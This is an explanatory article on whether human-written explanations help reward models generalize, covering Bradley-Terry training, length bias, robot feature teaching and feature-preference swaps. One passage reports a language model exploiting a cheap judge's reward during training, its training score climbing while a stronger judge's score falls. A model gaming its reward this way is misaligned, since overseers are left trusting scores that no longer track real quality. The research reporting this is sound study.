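# Do explanations written for humans improve how reward models generalize?

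## Reward models, ambiguous preferences and what an explanation could add

A reward model is a learned function that takes a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot's path past a table, and scores how well it matches what people want. Developers use reward models for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described learning the reward from a user's feedback, then training an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to earn as much of that reward as it can. They hoped this would remove a class of problems with badly specified goals, provided the data are right and "the reward model generalizes correctly".

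A reward model learns from a limited set of human judgments and then scores behaviour that no human has judged. People who compare two options usually know more than their choice shows, because they could also say why they made it. Several research groups have collected these reasons too, hoping that a reward model trained on them will still score accurately where one trained only on choices fails. Whether this works is a separate question from whether the human reasons are responsible when it does.

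### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most reward models learn from preference pairs: two options, with a label for the one a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, links these labels to rewards. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.50, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

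L = −average of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

over the training pairs. A pair whose recorded choice has probability 0.88 under the model contributes 0.13 to this average. At 0.50 the contribution is 0.69, and at 0.12 it is 2.13. For text, the model is usually a pretrained language model with a small added component, the reward head, which turns the network's internal activations (its hidden states) into a single number.

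Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that this loss constrains only differences between rewards. Adding five to every reward doesn't change the loss, and this is harmless. It is more troublesome that two reward functions with the same differences on the training pairs have the same loss, however much they differ on everything else.

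### What counts as generalizing

The easiest test of generalization uses new pairs from the same source as the training data. A harder one introduces distribution shift, which means the test data differ from the training data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on preference labels from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The resulting reward model picked the preferred answer in 79.3% of unseen HelpSteer3 pairs, but in only 61.0% of pairs from Anthropic Helpful, another dataset of helpfulness comparisons. Random guessing would score 50%.

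Only part of that 18-point drop comes from the change of dataset. Anthropic Helpful is also a harder test, because the same base model scored only 72.6% there after training on Anthropic Helpful's own labels. The remaining gap of about 12 points is a better estimate of the effect of changing datasets, but it may still be too high, since Anthropic Helpful has more than six times as many training pairs. It is also unclear which difference between the datasets caused the drop. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens (word fragments) against 162 for Anthropic Helpful, the preferred answers average 389 against 56, and the annotators worked under different rules.

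Smaller changes to the prompts or answers also lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing some words of the answers with random ones cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%, while translating the prompts cut it to 70.3%. *reWordBench* (2025) found leading reward models brittle even under small edits that preserve the meaning or the correct ranking. Some reported drops need to be corrected for changes in test format before they count as evidence. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models score about 20 points lower on its mostly unseen prompts than on its predecessor, but it also asks for the best of four answers instead of the better of two, which lowers the expected score from guessing from 50% to 25%.

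The most demanding test is the quality of a policy (the agent's learned way of acting) after training against the reward. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including mistakes, so the reward itself causes part of the shift. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked a language model as it trained on medical questions, with a cheap language-model judge computing the reward by checking answers against written criteria. Every 20 steps, they had both this judge and a stronger one grade the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The stronger judge can be wrong too, but if it were only stricter by a constant amount, its score would not have fallen while the other rose. Writing the criteria in plain language did not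 prevent the model from exploiting the reward.

A more accurate reward model can also fail to produce a better policy. *Reward Auditor* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.26 (p = 0.47) between a reward model's change in accuracy under perturbation and the win rate of the policy trained on it. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate relation, but it does not support using one measure as a proxy for the other. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on their benchmark tracks results well when the reward model picks the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning, the outcome also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same base model. An explanation that adds five points of accuracy may therefore not improve the policy, and measuring accuracy alone cannot show whether it does.

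### Correct, or merely longer?

A small example shows how preferences can leave a reward undetermined. Suppose a reward model scores answers by two features, correctness and length, with a weight on each:

r = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × length.

In every training pair, the preferred answer is one unit more correct and one unit longer, so the difference in reward is w₁ + w₂. All weights with the same sum fit the data equally well, and more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish between them. The loss keeps falling as the sum grows, so this example assumes that training stops when the sum reaches 2.

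| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Training pairs (1, 1) | Correct answer shorter (1, −1) | Correct answer much longer (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (3, −1) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

The entries are the probabilities that each reward gives to the correct answer. When the correct answer is the shorter one, the reward model with weights (1, 1) gives it a probability of 0.5, while the one with weights (2, 0) does as well as it did in training. Length is a spurious feature here because it correlates with the preferred answer but is not why anyone preferred it.

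The rows fit the data equally well, so which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it favour one rule over another. Gradient descent (training by small corrections) from weights of zero raises both weights equally and arrives at (1, 1). A penalty on the squares of the weights gives the same result, since 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². The default is therefore the reward that fails on the short correct answer. Roboticists call this kind of failure causal confusion.

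Now suppose the annotator adds the reason "because it is correct". That rules out any weight on length and leaves (2, 0). A developer could act on the reason by deleting the length feature, or by penalizing the model whenever its reward changes with length alone.

One more label could also have had much of the same effect as the reason. If the training set contained a pair in which the correct answer was shorter and still preferred, each correction for that pair would raise the weight on correctness and lower the weight on length by the same amount. The weights would move from (1, 1) towards (2, 0), still summing to 2. The reason is valuable where such pairs are rare or expensive, but much less so where an annotator could supply one as quickly as writing a sentence.

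Testing only on short correct answers can be misleading. The weights (3, −1) score highest on such a test, at 0.98, but fail when the correct answer is four units longer than its rival.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in practice. They collected three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: an incorrect one, a correct one of similar length (184 and 171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that tracks correctness should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model, built on the language model DeBERTa, performed at chance when the answers were of similar length but favoured the padded correct answers at a high rate, so it must have been responding mostly to length. Several newer models,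 trained on data curated to counter a preference for long answers, had the opposite bias and penalized padding enough to score some concise wrong answers above padded correct ones.

Real preference data are less ambiguous than the example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes longer answers as systematically over-represented among preferred ones, but the imbalance can be modest. In the three helpfulness datasets that Le and colleagues used, the preferred answer was the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs. In their three harmlessness datasets the figure was 34% to 43%, so a reward model that had learned to favor length would be wrong more often than right there. In thousands of pairs across these datasets, the preferred answer is the shorter one, so a stated reason can add less than it would in a dataset where the preferred answer is always longer. However, length is only one of many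 features that a model could learn to reward instead of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that suppressing one such feature can make a model rely more on others that accompany it, such as flattery or a confident tone. The reason "because it is correct" would exclude all of these at once, if a model can be made to follow it, while "not because it is longer" would exclude only length.

### Features, concepts and rationales

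An explanation, in the sense that matters here, is anything a person could read as the reason for a judgment. Researchers have used three forms:

- A feature is a measurable property of an option, such as a robot's distance from a table. The explanation names the features that count, and the reward depends on those.
- A concept is a property that people name and recognise, such as "bone spur" or "helpful", which a model learns to predict. In a concept bottleneck model, the final prediction uses the predicted concepts and nothing else.
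- A rationale is a short text saying why one option was preferred. It can serve as an extra training target, or a generative reward model can write one out before giving its verdict.

These forms restrict the learner to different degrees. Deleting the length feature prevents the reward from depending on length directly. Using a rationale as an extra training target (an auxiliary loss) does not prevent this, because a model can learn to produce the right rationale and still compute its score from length.

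Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, try to close that gap for generative reward models. They argue that when training checks only the verdict, a model learns to rely on length or formatting and then writes a plausible criterion to match. Their model first lists the differences between two answers and sorts them into material ones, such as factual accuracy, and immaterial ones, such as decoration. It then judges the answers by criteria derived from the material differences. During reinforcement learning, a wrong verdict gets no reward, and a right one gets more reward the better the listed differences and criteria match a reference list. A large language model wrote the reference lists, and human preference labels were used only to filter them. So although the explanations are of a kind written for people, a gain from them would not show that human authorship matters.

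A reward model may also fail to use the reason in an explanation that a human wrote. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes agents that learned from both people's preferences and their justifications. The justifications still improved safety under distribution shift. But in a task where the agent had to stay on a road, the reward model became unreliable when the colours of both the road and the grass changed, most likely because it had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass despite the justifications.

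*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains a finished reward model rather than training one on explanations. It proposes a behaviour that might account for a score, then tests the proposal by editing the answers. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower it. The explanation describes what the reward model rewards, which may be very different from a person's reasons for preferring an answer. Such explanations can still guide which extra labels to collect for training. When He and colleagues found that the model rewarded superficial behaviours, they made new training pairs in which the rejected answer displays the behaviour, and retrained the model on them.

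### Three versions of the claim

"Explanations improve generalization" can mean at least three things, and the same improved score can support any of them.

In the information version, a reason supplies information that the labels leave open, as "because it is correct" does in the example, so any other source of the same information should work as well. In the more ambitious abstraction version, the properties people name are the right variables for a reward, because what people want stays stable when expressed in those terms and shifts when expressed in others. In the regularization version, training a model to predict any structured extra target makes it harder for the model to overfit the preference labels, and human reasons are just one such target.

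| Version | Control it needs | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The same annotation effort spent on more preference pairs, including pairs that separate the competing features | The extra pairs help as much as the reasons |
| Abstraction | Equally informative targets that are not human concepts, such as features found by an algorithm | The non-human targets generalize as well |
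| Regularization | Reasons shuffled between pairs, unrelated targets, or methods with no explanations | Shuffled reasons lose the gain |

The first comparison has to account for the time spent writing reasons. If writing a reason takes as long as judging three more pairs, the model trained without reasons should get three extra pairs for each reason. Shuffling the reasons among the pairs is easy and informative because it preserves their vocabulary and length and breaks only their connection to the pairs. But if every pair has the same reason, as in the example, shuffling changes nothing, and the experimenter has to substitute a false reason such as "because it is longer".

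Machine-written explanations are a weak control for testing the abstraction version, because language models learn their concepts from human text. If these explanations work as well as human ones, people don't need to write them, but human concepts may still be necessary. Testing the abstraction version requires a target that departs from those concepts while carrying as much information about the preference, and such targets are hard to build.

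### Regularizing without explanations

The regularization version has a strong competitor to offer. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, started from the concern that a new, randomly initialized reward head distorts the features that a language model acquired in pretraining. They kept the model's text-generating output alongside the reward head and trained both on the same hidden states, with the combined loss

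L = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss.

In the simplest variant, the second term trains the model to generate the preferred answers. With 400,000 training pairs, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.2% on the training distribution and from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, an outside set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With only 40,000 pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment rose more, from 70.3% to 78.7%. The regularized model also did better when 7-billion-parameter reward models chose among up to 405 candidate answers per prompt. A separate reference model scored its choices at about 1.5 and the ordinary model's at about 0.5.

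This method uses no explanations, yet it produces a small gain in distribution and a large one under distribution shift, the pattern that an advocate of explanations would hope to see. A model trained on explanations therefore needs to be compared with this method, the obvious alternative, and not only with plain Bradley-Terry training.

ANCHOR, a newer method from Le and colleagues, penalizes a model when its hidden states drift from those of a frozen copy of the original. They tested it in a setting where a strong model learns from a weaker model's preference labels. After training on HelpSteer3, the Llama model scored 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful with ANCHOR, compared with 54.4% after ordinary training on the same labels. On HelpSteer3 itself, ANCHOR raised accuracy from 75.7% to 77.6%. Blunter ways of limiting how much the model changes, namely stopping early, blending the new weights with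 the old and penalizing changes in the weights, gained about 4 points over the weak labeller on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 8.2 for ANCHOR, although the weight penalty did better on a third dataset, UltraFeedback. ANCHOR also chose the best of four answers 2.2 points more often than ordinary training. But Qwen3-8B, another open model, scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful after training on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR, below the weak labeller's 59.4%.

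One rival method in these experiments, SEAM, did use reasons: the strong model writes rationales based on principles, and the weak model then picks the label. With Llama and HelpSteer3, SEAM had the highest accuracy on Anthropic Helpful, 62.9%, but only 58.4% on HelpSteer3 itself, almost 16 points below the weak labeller. Testing only on Anthropic Helpful, the outside dataset, would have made the rationales look like a clear success.

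## Teaching a robot one feature at a time

Robot arms are convenient for testing what naming a feature adds, because roboticists often write the reward as a weighted sum of a few measurable properties, like the sum of correctness and length above. An engineer normally chooses those properties in advance, and if one that matters to the user is missing, no set of weights can express what the user wants. The usual alternative is deep inverse reinforcement learning (deep IRL), in which a neural network learns the reward from demonstrations of the task, using the raw positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it as input. The network can represent almost any preference, but many different rewards fit a handful of demonstrations. For example, steering a cup around a laptop fits both a reward for protecting the laptop and a reward for curved paths.

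*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced FERL, in which a person teaches the robot a feature it is missing separately from the reward. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to rewards built entirely from taught features.

### Noticing that a feature is missing

Suppose an arm is carrying a cup across a table, and its reward covers only the cup's angle and its height above the table. The planned path crosses a laptop, so the user pushes the arm sideways. The robot works out how the push changed its known features, and then finds the most efficient push that would have changed them in the same way. Its confidence that its features can explain the correction is

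β̂ ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²),

where a is the actual push and a* the most efficient one. A sideways push hardly affects height or angle, so a much weaker push would have had the same effect on those features. The difference is large and the confidence is low. If it falls below a threshold (0.1 in the experiments, without extensive tuning), the robot pauses and asks the person to teach it a new feature. Otherwise it adjusts the weights of the features it already has.

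A clumsy push is inefficient too, so low confidence may only mean that the user was careless. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes this ambiguity as an open problem. More data would average out the noise, but a robot that has to decide during a task can't wait for it. The confidence score also doesn't indicate what the missing feature is, so the person has to identify it.

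### From a trace to comparison labels

The person teaches the feature with feature traces, which are partial trajectories along which the feature's value steadily falls. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person holds the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then does the same in other directions and from other heights. People are unreliable at assigning numbers to states, and feature traces don't require them to.

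Each state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every later state, so four states give six comparison labels. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 experiments, gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465. A network with two layers of 64 units learns a feature value for each state from these labels, using the Bradley-Terry model with feature values in place of rewards.

The training set also pairs the starts of different traces, and likewise their ends, and labels these pairs as ties. Without the ties, the network could assign one trace values from 1 to 0.6 and another values from 0.5 to 0.1, and still get the order within each trace right. Ten traces give 90 ties and about 4,650 ordered pairs, so Bobu and colleagues repeated the ties and gave them ten times the weight. When a trace can't run all the way from the highest value to the lowest, the person can state as a percentage where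 it starts or ends.

The 465 labels contain less information than 465 independent labels would, because a single ordering of the states implies all of them. But they compare individual states, whereas a demonstration shows only that a whole path is good.

The robot adds the learned feature to its reward with a weight of zero and returns to the push it couldn't explain. It changes the new weight in proportion to the difference between the feature's totals along the corrected and original paths, then plans a new path. In the 2022 extension, the robot starts with no features. The person teaches them one by one, and the robot then learns the weights from a few demonstrations.

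### Results with an expert teacher

An expert taught six features to a real seven-jointed robot arm, using up to 20 traces for each, or 40 for the two hardest. Bobu and colleagues compared the learned features with the intended ones on 10,000 states sampled from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and closeness to the laptop. The arm learned only the general shape of a more complex feature, which penalized being above either of two objects or passing between them.

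While learning these features, the network also picked up spurious correlations between positions and orientations when it received both, 36 numbers in all. This badly damaged two of the features, closeness to a person and closeness to a laptop in a new place. In the main experiments the researchers therefore supplied only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature. With just the nine relevant coordinates, the network also learned the fine structure of the two-object feature. So some of the success depended on an expert who had already removed misleading inputs.

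For the reward experiments, the researchers set up three tasks in which the robot knew two features and lacked a third. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and one known feature, and none to the other, the cup's angle. The deep IRL network received the same position inputs and the known features. It also had more data, because its demonstrations averaged 61 states, while the traces averaged 31. When the robot had to learn everything from scratch, FERL used up to 10 traces per feature plus one to three demonstrations, while deep IRL used 10 to 30 demonstrations. With three features, that is roughly 1,100 recorded states for FERL and 1,900 for deep IRL.

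The researchers measured each learned reward's error on the 10,000 test states. They also planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions and scored the paths with the true reward. FERL did better in every row of this table except the last, where there was no reliable difference.

| Features taught | Teacher | Measure | F statistic | Share of variation due to method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
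| One missing feature | Expert | Reward error | 335.5 | 36% |
| One missing feature | Expert | Path quality | 15.0 | 2.5% |
| All features | Expert | Reward error | 148.8 | 22% |
| All features, two harder tasks | Expert | Path quality | 5.7 | 1.4% |
| One missing feature | Novices | Reward error | 41.2 | 40% |
| All features | Novices | Reward error | Not significant | – |

The shares are calculated from the published F statistics and exclude variation explained by the other factors in each analysis. They suggest a large gain in reward accuracy and a much smaller one in behaviour. The rows are not strictly comparable, because path quality also varies with how hard each start and goal are. Even so, the evidence about behaviour is weak. When all features were taught from scratch, the difference in path quality was not significant across the three tasks combined. It became significant (p <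 0.02) only after the researchers left out the easiest task, where the reward depended on table height alone and deep IRL planned equally good paths.

### When novices supplied the traces

Because of the pandemic, the user study took place in a simulator, where 12 people from the campus, all with technical backgrounds, dragged the arm with a mouse. After practising on one feature, each participant gave 10 traces for each of three others. The features they taught had much smaller errors than untrained networks. The difference between novices and experts was not significant (p = 0.096), but with 12 participants this is weak evidence that novices and experts teach equally well.

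When only one feature was missing, rewards built on the novices' features still beat deep IRL, even though deep IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the physical arm. The advantage disappeared when all the features came from novices. Bobu and colleagues think the awkward two-dimensional interface may be responsible. Several participants complained about it, but the researchers haven't repeated the experiment on a real arm.

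An expert still provided the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights. More importantly, the researchers told the participants which features to teach. The study therefore shows that people can teach a feature, but not that they would choose the right one.

### Learning a feature that nobody named

A robot can also try to learn the missing feature from the preferences themselves. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) started with four hand-written features of driving: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. They added the output of a small neural network as a fifth feature, without specifying what it should represent, and trained the network on each driver's choices between pairs of simulated trajectories.

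Fifteen licensed drivers took part. For each driver, 70 pairs were used for training, 30 for choosing among training runs and 75 for testing. The extra feature raised accuracy on the test pairs by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers, and the gains were largest for drivers whose choices the hand-written features had predicted poorly. The exception was the driver whose choices those features already predicted best. For this driver, the best path under the new reward was also unsafe, while the other 14 drivers' best paths stayed on the road and avoided collisions.

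For one driver, the learned feature combined heading, distance from the other car and position on the road, with high values just to the other car's left. This combination isn't an obvious human concept, so a reward model can fill a gap in its features without anyone naming what was missing. But the test involved little distribution shift, because the training and test pairs both showed paths optimized for weighted sums of the same four features. It can't show whether such a combination would generalize as well as a named feature to a different road.

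### The person's choice or the form of the input

FERL differs from deep IRL in several ways: someone picks the feature, the person gives traces instead of demonstrations, and the reward is a weighted sum of features. Bobu and colleagues tested the last difference separately by learning weighted sums of up to 10 random features. These did worse than deep IRL, so using a weighted sum doesn't help by itself.

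The FERL paper gives three reasons for the method's advantage. First, teaching features separates learning what matters from learning how to weigh it. Second, traces include bad states, which good demonstrations mostly avoid. Third, traces rank individual states. Only the first reason depends on features. A person could instead give a trace along which the whole situation gets steadily worse, without naming a feature, and the robot would still get rankings of individual states, including bad ones. The experiments don't include this control, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from the choice of feature.

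A later method doesn't ask people to name features, but it still asks them a question designed to shape the representation. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three trajectories and asked which two were most similar. They trained a network to place similar trajectories close together, then trained rewards on top of it. They compared this with networks pretrained on an equal number of ordinary preference queries. With 1,000 queries each, the similarity-trained network led to the most accurate rewards in both simulated environments, a small grid and a robot arm. With 100 queries on the arm, the basic version of SIRL performed at chance.

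Networks pretrained on preferences often did worse than an untrained network, probably because they had learned features specific to the training preferences. This conflicts less with the driving study than it seems to, because Katz and colleagues predicted more choices by the same driver, while SIRL's test rewards combined the underlying features in new ways.

SIRL's advantage over preference queries suggests that part of FERL's gain could be achieved without named features. But the simulated person judged similarity using the same four features that defined the test rewards, so human abstractions may still be necessary. In a study with 10 real users, rewards learned on the similarity-trained network were more accurate than those learned on an untrained one (p = 0.025), but the researchers had described the two relevant features to the users beforehand. Bobu and colleagues concede that this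 almost "engineered" how the participants saw the task.

### Three objections

Many things people care about may be hard to demonstrate. Someone may want a robot to move "comfortably" without being able to guide it from more to less comfortable states, and a sharp constraint has no gradual change to demonstrate. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could propose informative starting states, or combine traces with other kinds of input. Similarity questions don't require people to break comfort down into parts, but some SIRL participants struggled when both features changed at once. If the robot already has the right features, people can say which of them decided a choice instead of providing traces.

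A wrong or missing feature can also do harm. A weighted sum can't express a preference that its features leave out, whereas a network working from raw states could. Bobu and colleagues wrote in a 2023 review that added structure is "useful only if correct". In the data they re-examined, good taught features had about a third of the raw state's error, but noisy ones had similar error to the raw state. The confidence check partly helps, because it may reveal that the features still fail to explain what the person does. Another proposal is to show people the learned feature, or behaviour based on it, and let them reject it.

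The most serious objection to the FERL experiments is that the true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features that the researchers taught. The correct answer was therefore among the few rewards that FERL could learn, while deep IRL had to find it among a great many. The researchers did need a known reward to score 10,000 states, and they gave deep IRL the known features and carefully varied demonstrations. The test states were also new, but the reward tests only moved the arm to new places, without introducing new kinds of objects or users with other concerns. The tests show that a correct feature generalizes better than a reward guessed from raw states. They don't show whether real preferences are weighted sums of the features people teach, and the driving study gives some reason for doubt, since four sensible features left room for improvement in 14 of 15 drivers.

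### From single features to aligned representations

The 2023 review also offers a general definition of what FERL was trying to achieve. Let φ_H be the features through which a person sees a situation and φ_R the robot's own representation of it. Their alignment is

ψ = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ × (number of dimensions of φ_R),

where the sum runs over situations and F is a linear map. Alignment is high when a simple transformation of the robot's representation recovers the person's, and when the robot's representation contains little else. The penalty λ discourages irrelevant dimensions, which could become spurious features.

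This definition makes "having the right features" measurable in principle, but nobody can observe φ_H directly. In the comparisons the review reproduces, the researchers specified φ_H themselves. The definition also assumes that the person's features are the right target, which the abstraction version of the claim would have to prove.

Even a correct feature may matter only in some situations. Distance from a stove, for example, matters only when the stove is hot. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, start with named features and learn how the context changes each one. They show a person two states and ask which better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the stove, or whether both respect it equally.

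This comes closer to isolating the effect of the named feature, because the rival method also learned from comparisons between two states, but in those the person chose the state they preferred overall. In the experiment where context affected a single feature, each method learned its representation from 100 comparisons. Across the simulated experiments, the feature questions reduced the number of preference queries needed for equal accuracy by a factor of 10, and improved accuracy by up to 15% with only 5 to 10 preference queries. These query counts exclude the comparisons used to learn the representation.

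Asking about a particular feature apparently does help when the form of the input is held constant. But the simulated users always knew which feature depended on context, and the test rewards were again weighted sums of the context-adjusted features. In a study with real people, 12 participants could teach their own contextual preferences this way, but the study doesn't establish how often people would pick the wrong feature.

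*Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to make part of that choice. The model uses a person's instruction and demonstrations to identify the relevant parts of the state, and training then penalizes the reward for depending on the other parts. In the FERL experiments, the researchers made a similar selection by hand when they removed either positions or orientations from the network's input.

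## Asking people which features decided their choice

A feature trace teaches a robot a property it lacks, but if the robot already has a list of properties, a person only has to say which of them decided a choice. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added this question to ordinary comparisons. They showed people two simulated drives by an autonomous car, asked which one they preferred, and then asked which feature was most responsible. The reward was a weighted sum of seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and closeness to the middle of the lane.

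To learn from the answers, Basu and colleagues needed a model of how people choose a feature to name. They assumed that

P(the person names feature f) ∝ exp(k × w_f × |difference in f between the drives|),

where w_f is the feature's weight and k expresses how reliably people answer. If someone names speed, then speed probably contributed most to the difference in reward, but other features may have contributed too.

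Ten people each answered 20 of these combined questions and 20 plain comparisons, and the researchers learned one reward from each set. In 10 test situations, participants chose the drive planned with the reward from the combined questions 74% of the time. However, the combined questions collected more information, since a comparison provides at most one bit and picking one of seven features can add another 2.8. The study used the same number of pairs for both methods but did not equalize information or effort.

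The algorithm also chose different pairs. To make the feature answers useful, it picked drives that differed in only a few features, which may have made them easier to compare. In a pilot study, people's comparisons were much more reliable when they also answered feature questions. Under the fitted models, people would choose the better drive 94% of the time for a reward difference of 0.5, compared with 69% for plain comparisons. So some of the gain may have come from better comparisons rather than from the named features.

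### A preference for each feature

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, collected more detailed answers. In their main task, a person chooses the better of two mushrooms and then says which mushroom's colour they prefer, which one's smell, and so on. The method assumes that a mushroom's reward is a weighted sum of separate rewards for its colour, smell and other features. This makes it possible to apply the Bradley-Terry model to a single feature, with the reward for that feature in place of the total. Training minimizes

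L = (1 − β) × example loss + β × feature loss.

The example loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for whole mushrooms, and the feature loss sums the same kind of loss over individual features. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary preference training. Peng and colleagues tried a range of values and found 0.5 consistently worked best.

### Learning from what people leave out

The method asks people to describe which features were important to their choice, and also treats every feature they leave out as irrelevant. Peng and colleagues call this a pragmatic inference, because it goes beyond the literal content of the answer. If a feature was irrelevant, swapping its values between the two options shouldn't change the choice, so each swap produces a new training pair without asking the person another question.

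Suppose a person prefers ⟨0, 1⟩ to ⟨10, 2⟩ and mentions only the first feature, perhaps the amount of poison in a mushroom. Swapping the values of the second feature gives ⟨0, 2⟩ and ⟨10, 1⟩. The method adds this pair to the training data, with ⟨0, 2⟩ as the preferred option.

For a reward of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the preferred option's feature values minus the rejected option's are (−10, −1) in the original pair and (−10, 1) in the new one. Both pairs push w₁ down, but they push w₂ in opposite directions. If both weights start at zero, the pushes on w₂ cancel exactly and w₂ stays at zero.

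The additional label worked this way in the example of correctness and length, where the correct answer was shorter and still preferred. Here the reason produces that label automatically. The person could have given the same information by judging the swapped pair, so this part of the method fits the information version of the claim. But one short description can replace many such judgments.

"Did not matter" can mean that the unmentioned features didn't matter for this choice, given the values they had. On this cautious reading, the method only swaps those values between the two options. A bolder reading is that the features don't matter in general, so the method can give them any value.

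The bold reading can create wrong labels. Suppose the true reward is −x₁ − 2x₂. The original options are then worth −2 and −14, and the person might not mention the second feature because it contributed so little to the difference. After the cautious swap, the rewards are −4 and −12, so the label is still correct. But the bold reading would also allow us to label ⟨0, 9⟩ as better than ⟨10, 1⟩, even though their rewards are −18 and −12.

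Peng and colleagues chose the cautious reading and left comparing the two readings for later work. But even cautious swaps can mislead a model. Both labels in this example are correct, yet together they lead the model to learn a weight of 0 for a feature whose true weight is −2. Correcting the error requires other pairs in which the second feature makes a bigger difference.

### Mushrooms and flights

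The mushrooms had six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values. Peng and colleagues created rewards that depended on one, three or all six features, and simulated a user who answered every question perfectly. They compared four kinds of training: comparisons alone, comparisons with feature preferences, comparisons with swaps, and all three together. They scored each by the probability that its learned reward assigned to the truly best mushrooms.

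The full method needed the fewest pairs to learn an accurate reward, and plain comparisons did worst. Feature preferences and swaps each helped on its own. The advantage grew as fewer features mattered, as one would expect from the number of possible swaps. With one relevant feature, a single comparison can produce up to 31 new pairs, because there are 2⁵ − 1 ways to swap some of the other five. With three relevant features the maximum is 7, and with six there is nothing to swap.

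The second task used descriptions that people had written for an earlier study of flight booking. Flights had eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. One person wrote, "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, turned each description into a list of relevant and irrelevant features. Across 20 reward functions, the full method again learned faster than a method that used plain comparisons.

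This result is more encouraging because the method probably treated many relevant features as irrelevant and still did better than plain comparisons. The weights were drawn at random from five values, one of which was zero. If all five were equally likely, more than six of the eight features mattered on average, whereas the person quoted above mentioned two. But without results for the swaps alone, we can't tell whether the feature preferences made up for bad swaps.

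### Effort, time and frustration

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online and divided them into three groups of 12. One group only compared mushrooms, another also gave a preference for each feature, and the third described the important features as well. Everyone answered 30 questions. Rewards trained on the third group's answers were the most accurate, especially when few features mattered.

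People who gave feature preferences without descriptions found it harder than the first group to describe what they preferred (p = 0.02), were more frustrated (p = 0.01) and took longer (p = 0.03). The group that gave descriptions did not differ significantly from the first group in difficulty (p = 0.43), frustration (p = 0.19) or time (p = 0.41). Peng and colleagues concluded that people find it more natural to describe the important features than to give feedback on all of them.

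The study is too small to establish that giving reasons took no extra time. With 12 people per group, a test comparing times has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation or larger. If reasons did take no extra time, comparing the methods at equal numbers of pairs would be fair.

The participants also weren't expressing their own preferences. The researchers gave them the reward functions and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, so they already knew which features mattered. The study shows that people who know the relevant features can report them accurately enough to train a reward model, but it doesn't show that people know the reasons for their own preferences.

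Other evidence is fairly favourable. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then rate how much each attribute had influenced them. The average correlation between these ratings and weights estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is the situation where swapping helps most, but only 15% did for films. However, the researchers asked about every attribute, so their results don't show what people would leave out of a description.

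### When silence misleads

People often don't mention what they take for granted. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, give the example of a user who asks a robot to throw away a can and expects it to keep away from electronics, though the request doesn't mention the laptop on the way. Their method looks for pairs of demonstrations that differ in a way the request doesn't explain, then asks a language model which hidden preference might be responsible. If the model is uncertain, the robot asks the person.

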